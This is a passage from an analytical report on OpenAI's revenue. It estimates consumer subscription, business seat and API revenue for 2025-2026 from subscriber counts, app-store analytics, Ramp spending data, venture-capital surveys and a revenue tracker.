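The same forecast implies that Pro had about 500,000 subscribers in 2025. OpenAI expected 122 million consumer subscribers in 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026). Subtracting Go and Plus leaves about 1 million for Pro, which OpenAI expected to be double the 2025 number. Rounding makes the subtraction unreliable on its own, but OpenAI also expected Pro to stay below 1% of the 2026 total, so the 2025 number was at most about 600,000.

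OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (27 February 2026) announced more than 50 million "consumer subscribers" and listed more than 9 million paying business users separately. It also described January and February as on track to be the best months yet for new subscribers. A record number of new subscribers doesn't necessarily mean record growth in the total, because some subscribers cancel. If 6 million people subscribe and 5 million cancel, the total rises by only 1 million. The Wall Street Journal reported high churn among ChatGPT's users, according to Ynetnews' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO*.

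On 2 December 2026 OpenAI announced that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT. As Faisal points out, this total includes business subscriptions, while the 50 million from February that headlines compared it with covered only consumers. Adding February's business users brings that month's total to at least 59 million, so the like-for-like increase was at most about 70%, unless the new total was well above 100 million. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of the 100 million are individual subscribers, but even the combined total is below the 122 million consumer subscribers it forecast for the year.

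The day after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that user numbers would no longer be the company's most important measure before it went public, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). He wanted them to prioritize work that would raise revenue soon.

At monthly prices of $20 for Plus, $5 for Go and $200 for Pro, OpenAI's 2025 subscribers would bring in about $995 million a month. OpenAI forecast about two and a half times as many subscribers for 2026, but at the same prices they would bring in about $940 million a month, or 5% less. If every Go subscriber paid the American price of $8, revenue would rise by 28%, still far less than the number of subscribers. Multiplying the 100 million by $20 is therefore unreliable, but multiplying subscribers by $20 works reasonably well for 2025, when nearly all of them were on Plus.

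### Consumer revenue from subscriber counts

If all 35 million subscribers in July 2025 paid $20 a month, OpenAI earned $700 million a month from them, or $8.4 billion a year. That is 70% of the $12 billion run rate that Reuters reported late that month, and it matches the consumer share the Financial Times reported.

The match is partly luck, because not everyone paid $20. Each row of the table changes one assumption. Only the Pro adjustment has much evidence behind it. FutureSearch estimated at least 125,000 Pro subscribers in early 2025, and the forecast implies about 500,000 by the end of the year, so 300,000 is a reasonable guess for July. The other rows are hypothetical cases that show how much each factor could matter.

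| Assumption | Annualized revenue | Share of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $20 | $8.4 billion | 70% |
| 300,000 subscribers pay $200 for Pro | $9.0 billion | 75% |
| A third pay local prices 25% lower | $7.7 billion | 64% |
| A third pay through an app store that keeps 30%, and OpenAI records only the rest | $7.6 billion | 63% |
| A quarter have annual plans with two months free | $8.1 billion | 67% |
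| All four changes together | $7.3 billion | 61% |

Local pricing could matter because about 85% of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, according to TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users and 5M enterprise seats* (2025). But people in richer countries are presumably more likely to pay for Plus, so subscribers are probably less spread out than users. Go had no effect in July. By the end of the year, its 3 million subscribers were worth about $180 million annually at $5 a month each, less than 1% of OpenAI's run rate.

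As with Azure sales, the effect of app-store fees depends on how OpenAI accounts for them. If it records the full $20 as revenue and the store's cut as an expense, the fee doesn't affect this estimate. Annual plans affect the estimate only if they are discounted.

So the July count supports a consumer share between 60% and 75%. It also supports the view that the Financial Times' 70% figure left out business seats, since Plus and Pro subscribers alone could account for all of it.

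The same method can be applied to the beginning and end of 2025, using list prices and the Pro estimates above.

| Time | Consumer run rate from subscriber counts | Consumer run rate from executives' or press percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $4.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| July 2025 | $9.0 billion | $8.4 billion |
| End of 2025 | $11.9 billion | $12.8 billion |

The two methods agree to within 10% each time. The year-end estimate is 56% of the $21.4 billion run rate, a little below Friar's 60%. Discounts and fees would widen this gap. If OpenAI had collected 10% less than list price from its subscribers, they would have provided only half of its revenue, which is hard to reconcile with Friar's figure. Either most subscribers paid close to full price or OpenAI had more of them in December than in the forecast's starting figures. Rounding in Friar's 60% could also explain some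 of the gap.

Subscriber counts also give an estimate of the average number of subscribers over the year. If the number rose in a straight line from 15.5 million in January to 35 million in mid-July, and in another straight line to 47.5 million (including Pro) at the end of December, the average was about 32.6 million.

1. At $20 a month, 32.6 million subscribers pay $7.8 billion over the year.
2. If Pro grew steadily from 125,000 to 500,000 subscribers, the extra $180 a month that each one paid adds about $0.7 billion.
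3. Go subscribers paid about $15 a month less than Plus subscribers, which takes off $0.1 billion.

The total is $8.4 billion, or 64% of audited revenue, which is within the $8.3 billion to $8.9 billion that Friar's percentages and the reported seat revenue left for consumers. FutureSearch badly overestimated Team in 2024, so its January count may also be off, but an error of 2 million would change the total by only about $130 million.

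### Business seats

| Date | Seats | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2 million | Paying business users |
| June 2025 | 3 million | Paying business users |
| August 2025 | 5 million | Enterprise seats |
| 5 November 2025 | More than 7 million | ChatGPT for Work seats |
| 27 February 2026 | More than 9 million | Paying business users |

The June count covers Enterprise, Team and Edu, according to Paoli (2025) in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI 'earned every penny' of the $10 billion*. OpenAI doesn't specify in its later posts whether the total still includes Edu. Maginative described August's 5 million as "paying business customers", which sounds like companies, but TBPN Digest makes clear that Friar meant seats, so a customer with 10,000 seats adds 10,000 to the count.

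The November count comes from OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025). Dividing the 7 million seats by the 1 million customers in the title would also be a mistake, because some of those customers use only the API.

According to the same post, seats had risen 40% in two months. That implies about 5 million in early September, the same as Friar's total a month earlier. Seats may have barely grown in August and then grown quickly in the autumn, although rounding could hide a difference of several hundred thousand. Enterprise seats had grown ninefold in a year, much faster than seats overall, so a growing share of seats were on the plan that has no list price.

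OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a seat count for December. A straight line between the November and February totals gives about 8 million at the end of the year.

### Seat revenue from seat counts

At Team's price of $25 per seat per month with annual billing, the 7 million seats in November would be worth $2.1 billion a year, or 10% of the year-end run rate, and 8 million would be worth $2.4 billion, or 11%. At the monthly-billing price of $30, 8 million seats would be worth $2.9 billion, or 13%.

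Big customers and universities probably pay less than this for a basic seat. If 2 million of the 8 million seats cost $5 a month and the rest cost $25, the average would be $20 and the total would fall to $1.9 billion. But some customers pay more than the price of a seat, because they buy credits for extra use or have OpenAI build customised services.

Full-year revenue suggests that the additions outweighed the discounts. Assuming steady growth between the seat counts, the average over 2025 was about 4.25 million seats. Those seats would have brought in $1.3 billion at $25 a month each or $1.5 billion at $30. OpenAI's documents reportedly show $2 billion in revenue from business ChatGPT, which works out to about $39 per seat per month.

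SoftBank could explain the difference. If the $2 billion includes all of SoftBank's $867 million, other customers paid about $1.1 billion, or roughly $22 per seat, which is believable after discounts. Their average would be slightly higher because the seat count includes SoftBank's own seats. Rounding could also explain the difference, since the average would be $29 if the $2 billion was really $1.5 billion.

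At $39 a month, 8 million seats would be worth $3.7 billion a year, or 17% of the run rate at the end of 2025. A range of $2.4 billion to $3.7 billion is therefore reasonable for seats at that point, though heavy discounts could make the true figure lower. Subtracting that range from the $8.6 billion for enterprises in Friar's split leaves $4.9 billion to $6.2 billion for the API and any other business sales.

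That is about twice what the API earned over the whole year, which is consistent with its rapid growth. At the start of 2025 the enterprise run rate was about $1.7 billion. Business seats accounted for $0.6 billion of it (2 million seats at $25 a month), leaving about $1 billion for the API. Growth at a constant rate from $1 billion to between $4.9 billion and $6.2 billion would produce revenue of $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion for the year, close to the $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion estimated from the investor documents.

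ChatGPT as a whole missed its 2025 revenue target, according to Ynetnews, even though OpenAI's total revenue slightly exceeded the company's September forecast. If the target was the "almost $10B" in that forecast, the API or other products must have done better than expected. The subscriber and seat counts are too imprecise to confirm this, because consumer revenue of $8.4 billion plus seat revenue of $1.3 billion to $2 billion puts ChatGPT at $9.7 billion to $10.4 billion, a range that includes the target. OpenAI may instead have set its staff a higher target than the one it showed investors, in which case ChatGPT could have missed it without any other product beating its forecast.

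## Spending data and surveys from outside OpenAI

Most figures for OpenAI's revenue come from its executives, announcements or leaked documents. A few outside companies track what customers pay instead. Analytics firms estimate purchases in phone apps, a corporate-card company sees which businesses pay for AI, and venture capital firms survey the people who buy it.

### Purchases in the app stores

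People can subscribe to ChatGPT on OpenAI's website or in its phone apps. If they subscribe in an app, Apple or Google collects the money and keeps a fee. Apple and Google don't publish sales for individual apps, so analytics firms estimate them from their own data and figures that developers share.

Appfigures' *ChatGPT Is the Fastest App to Hit $5 Billion on Mobile* puts spending in the ChatGPT app at $2.8 billion in 2025, up from $527 million in 2024. TechSpot reports that Sensor Tower, a rival firm, estimates $3.4 billion for 2025. Only TikTok and Google One took in more that year, according to Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026).

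Appfigures had estimated $2.5 billion as of 18 December, as reported in PYMNTS's *Consumers Spent $2.5 Billion in ChatGPT Mobile App in 2025*. Spending in the last two weeks of the year accounts for about half of the increase, and the rest is due to revision or rounding.

The stores' fees may explain why the two firms disagree. *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future*, an article by Ariel at Appfigures, says that Appfigures' revenue estimates exclude the fee unless the firm specifies otherwise, but it also calls the money "consumer spending". If the $2.8 billion estimate is what OpenAI received and the $3.4 billion estimate is what customers paid, the average fee would be 18%, which is plausible because the stores take 30% of some subscriptions and 15% of others.

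Either way, the apps brought in between a third and 40% of consumer revenue, which is estimated from subscriber counts at about $8.4 billion. The remaining $5 billion or more came through the website, where app analytics firms can't measure it. Even if customers paid $3.4 billion through the apps and the stores kept 30%, OpenAI received $2.4 billion, so individual subscribers provided at least 18% of its audited revenue for 2025. This minimum is far below other estimates of the consumer share, but it doesn't rely on OpenAI's statements about its customers.

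Ariel estimates monthly app revenue at $99 million in February 2025, $212 million in April and $338 million in December. The jump in spring fits the rise in weekly users from 400 million to 500 million between February and the end of March. App revenue then grew more slowly, rising 59% between April and December, while OpenAI's run rate more than doubled between June and December.

App purchases therefore made up a shrinking share of OpenAI's sales in the second half of the year. A shift towards business customers would cause this, so the app data support Friar's account without relying on her percentages. Subscribers switching from the apps to the website would also cause it, but there is little sign of that. December's app revenue annualizes to about $4.1 billion, a third of the consumer run rate estimated from subscriber counts, and the proportion was the same for the whole year.

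Ariel also estimates that 10 million to 12 million people subscribe through the apps, but concedes the method is rough. The estimate is probably too low. With 11 million subscribers, reaching $338 million would require more than 600,000 of them to pay $200 a month for Pro, but OpenAI seems to have had only about 500,000 Pro subscribers in total. About 15 million app subscribers would fit better.

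Americans had spent $1.2 billion of the app's first $3 billion, by Ariel's estimate, far more than their share of ChatGPT's users would suggest.

Household card data could in principle show how much consumers paid OpenAI on its website. Research firms collect card transactions from panels of consumers, and the record of monthly payments to OpenAI shows when someone subscribes and cancels. If the person subscribed in an app, though, the payment usually goes to Apple or Google, so the panel can miss it. A panel from one country also can't represent subscribers worldwide. Few results of this kind for ChatGPT in 2025 are public, so estimates of what consumers paid on the website still rely on subscriber counts.

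### Businesses that pay OpenAI

Ramp, an American company, issues corporate cards and pays invoices for its customers. Its monthly AI Index measures the share of those customers that pay for AI. The index covered more than 30,000 businesses when Ramp launched it in spring 2025, and Ramp's data later grew to cover more than 50,000 businesses spending over $100 billion a year, according to Ramp's guide to the data. Ramp identifies AI purchases from the merchant's name and the items on each receipt or bill. It counts a firm as an OpenAI customer in any month when the firm pays OpenAI any amount.

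Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that 36.8% of the firms paid OpenAI in December 2025, a record, and 16.7% paid Anthropic. OpenAI's share had fallen in two of the previous three months before rising two percentage points in December. Firms spent more on both OpenAI's subscriptions and its API that month, but Ramp gave no amounts for either.

The weak autumn is surprising because OpenAI reported that business seats rose 40% in the two months to early November. Perhaps existing customers bought more seats while few new firms signed up. The growth may also have come from customers outside the United States, whom Ramp's index doesn't cover.

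In January 2026 the share of firms paying OpenAI slipped to 35.9%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, around the time Altman announced the $1 billion jump in API revenue. The share can fall while revenue rises because Ramp's index counts a firm with one $25 seat the same as a firm with a $1 million API bill.

Spending on AI varies widely between firms. According to Ramp, the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee a month in September 2026, while the typical firm in the top 10% spent $813 and the typical firm in the top 1% spent $9,568. If one of 100 equal-sized firms spent at the highest rate, nine at the middle rate and 90 at the lowest, the biggest spender would provide 52% of the revenue and the 90 small spenders 8%. OpenAI could therefore lose dozens of those small spenders and still increase its revenue if the other firms spent more.

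Ramp revised its method for the index in June 2026, when it also added spending per employee (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). Comparing December's 36.8% with OpenAI's 40.6% in September 2026 would therefore mix real growth with the change in method.

Ramp's customers also aren't typical. Ramp describes them as "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses". In December 46.6% of them paid for AI, while a Census Bureau survey of American businesses around that time found that 18% used it at all. In JPMorganChase's payment data, after six months only 10% of the 2025 cohort of small businesses had ever paid for AI.

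Firms often pay more than one AI company, so a new Anthropic customer is not necessarily a lost OpenAI customer. About 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp probably also pay for OpenAI, which would be about 15% of all firms. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) instead reports that 79% of OpenAI's customers also pay for Anthropic, probably because it reversed the two names. That would mean 28% of all firms paid for both, which is impossible because only 19.5% paid for Anthropic.

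### OpenAI's share of the API market

The best-known outside estimates of API spending come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo discloses the investment in its reports, but it has an interest in showing Anthropic ahead.

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate in Menlo's annual report that OpenAI received 27% of what enterprises spent on model APIs in 2025, compared with 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 American decision-makers at companies already using AI in November 2025. The respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo then gave more weight to larger applications and compared the results with published financial figures. It separately estimated the whole API market at $12.5 billion.

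OpenAI's share had been 34% in Menlo's 2024 report, which Willison (2024) quotes, and 50% in 2023. Menlo put the API market at $3.5 billion in 2024, so OpenAI's share fell while its implied revenue rose:

- 2024: 34% of $3.5 billion = $1.2 billion
- 2025: 27% of $12.5 billion = $3.4 billion

OpenAI's share shrank by about a fifth, but the market grew to more than 3.5 times its earlier size, so OpenAI's implied API revenue nearly tripled.

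The direction is more trustworthy than the amounts. Menlo's $3.4 billion is well above the $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion that the investor documents and Friar's percentages support. Its estimate for Anthropic is also too high. Anthropic's 40% would be worth $5 billion, but 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the company's entire 2025 revenue, including subscriptions as well as the API, at about $4.6 billion.

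Sales through Azure could explain part of the excess for OpenAI. Menlo excludes model serving by cloud companies from its market total, but a respondent who runs an OpenAI model on Azure would presumably report it as OpenAI's. If $1 billion of the $3.4 billion went through Azure, OpenAI would have recorded $200 million of that, and its API revenue would be $2.6 billion.

Another weakness is that Menlo uses the amount of work done by each model as a stand-in for spending. Prices differ, so a company's share of the work can differ from its share of spending. Ramp has data on both for customers that use its token cost tracker. In late September 2026, those firms bought 40.2% of their tokens from OpenAI, which received 44.2% of their token spending. Four weeks later, OpenAI had 37.2% of the tokens and 35.1% of the spending. In a $12.5 billion market, an error of four percentage points is $500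 million.

An earlier Menlo report measured usage, with no adjustment for spending. In its survey of 150 technical decision-makers in the summer of 2025, OpenAI had 25% of enterprise usage and Anthropic had 32% (Menlo Ventures, 2025). OpenAI's 27% in the later report is an estimate of its share of spending, so it doesn't show a recovery from the earlier 25%.

A survey by the venture capital firm a16z, which discloses its stake in OpenAI, produced nearly the opposite ranking. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies and put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on AI models at about 56%. They also cite the research firm YipitData, which tracked about 1,000 companies and found that roughly 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, through either an API or an application.

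The choice of companies probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that make AI coding tools. Menlo included start-ups' applications and estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%. Both surveys show OpenAI losing share to Anthropic. This shared finding is the most persuasive part of either report, because a16z had no incentive to find it.

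The a16z survey can't be scaled up to a revenue figure either. The companies surveyed spent an average of about $7 million each on AI models. If the 2,000 largest companies had all spent that much, with 56% going to OpenAI's models, the total for those models would have been $7.8 billion, far more than OpenAI earned from all its enterprise customers in 2025. Some of that money would have gone to Microsoft, but the survey also sought out companies that were already using AI, so its average may be too high for the whole group.

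Revenue from business seats is even harder to measure. Menlo estimates that spending on general workplace assistants was $7.2 billion in 2025 and names ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot as the leaders, but it doesn't give each product's share. The $2 billion in seat revenue from OpenAI's documents would be 28% of that total, a plausible share but only weak evidence that the $2 billion figure is right.

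Some work spending never reaches a company's accounts, so Ramp's data wouldn't include it. Tully and colleagues note that employees buy ChatGPT Plus with their own cards and that roughly 27% of its use is for work. If spending was proportional to use, about $2.3 billion of OpenAI's 2025 consumer revenue came from work use, slightly more than OpenAI earned from business seats.

### Testing a tracker against reported revenue

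TickerTrends, which sells estimates of companies' results, put OpenAI's ARR at $56.25 billion on 25 November 2026. According to Forlini, the reported run rate at the end of that month was roughly $50 billion, so the estimate was about an eighth too high.

The table compares other TickerTrends estimates with reported revenue. The July estimate comes from *Anthropic ARR达741亿美元，大幅领先OpenAI，但增速开始放缓* (华尔街见闻), and the later ones come from *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026). The reported August figure comes from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the July figure follows from the growth rates OpenAI gave for that month and quarter.

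| Date in 2026 | TickerTrends | Reported or implied run rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $41.3 billion | About $34 billion at the end of the month | At least 20% |
| 27 August | $44.5 billion | More than $40 billion | Less than 11% |
| 24 September | $50.4 billion | About $50 billion at the end of the month | 1% |
| 2 October | $55.2 billion | About $50 billion at the end of September | 10% |
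| 25 November | $56.25 billion | About $50 billion at the end of the month | 12% |

TickerTrends seems to start from OpenAI's own figures, though its post doesn't explain the method. Its estimate for January 2026 was $21.4 billion, the same as the run rate reported for the end of 2025. In July it calculated that OpenAI had grown 65.2% since OpenAI's last published figure, which implies a starting point of $25 billion, the run rate for February. The estimates are therefore not fully independent of OpenAI, and they became too high between its disclosures.

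The tracker was more accurate on the slowdown, though less so than its post suggests. Its estimate grew only 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November, which matches the reported stall, but it had jumped 9% in the eight days before 2 October. From 24 September to late November, the estimate grew 11.5%, while reported revenue hardly changed.

TickerTrends published the comparison on 4 December, as news of the stall spread. The same day, Elliott (2026) wrote in *Weakest Hand In A Slowing Market* that the stall hadn't surprised people who followed such estimates, so TickerTrends' clients had probably seen the slowdown earlier.

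A tracker can also be more accurate than a leak. TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's ARR at $50.4 billion five days before Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's usual method gave almost exactly the TickerTrends figure. AI companies' shares fell in October when the lower figure became public, according to Wheatley.

Ramp's token data are also consistent with the stall. Between late September and late October 2026, total token spending in its sample rose 8.9% while OpenAI's share fell from 44.2% to 35.1%, so spending on OpenAI's models fell by about 14%. Unlike in Menlo's figures for 2025, the market grew too slowly to make up for the lost share. Ramp warns that the firms using its token tool don't represent all its customers, so the 14% isn't an estimate of OpenAI's lost API revenue.

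### The revenue mix from outside data alone

OpenAI's audited revenue was $13.07 billion. Based on these figures alone, Appfigures' $2.8 billion of app purchases would be 21% of that total, and Menlo's implied $3.4 billion for the API would be 26%. The remaining $6.9 billion would be some combination of consumer subscriptions bought on the website, business seats and other sales.

Consumers' share would range from 21%, if none of that remainder came from them, to 74%, if all of it did. This range assumes Menlo's API estimate is accurate, but that estimate is probably too high. Narrowing the range requires OpenAI's own counts of subscribers and seats, because no outside firm has published a reliable total for web subscriptions.
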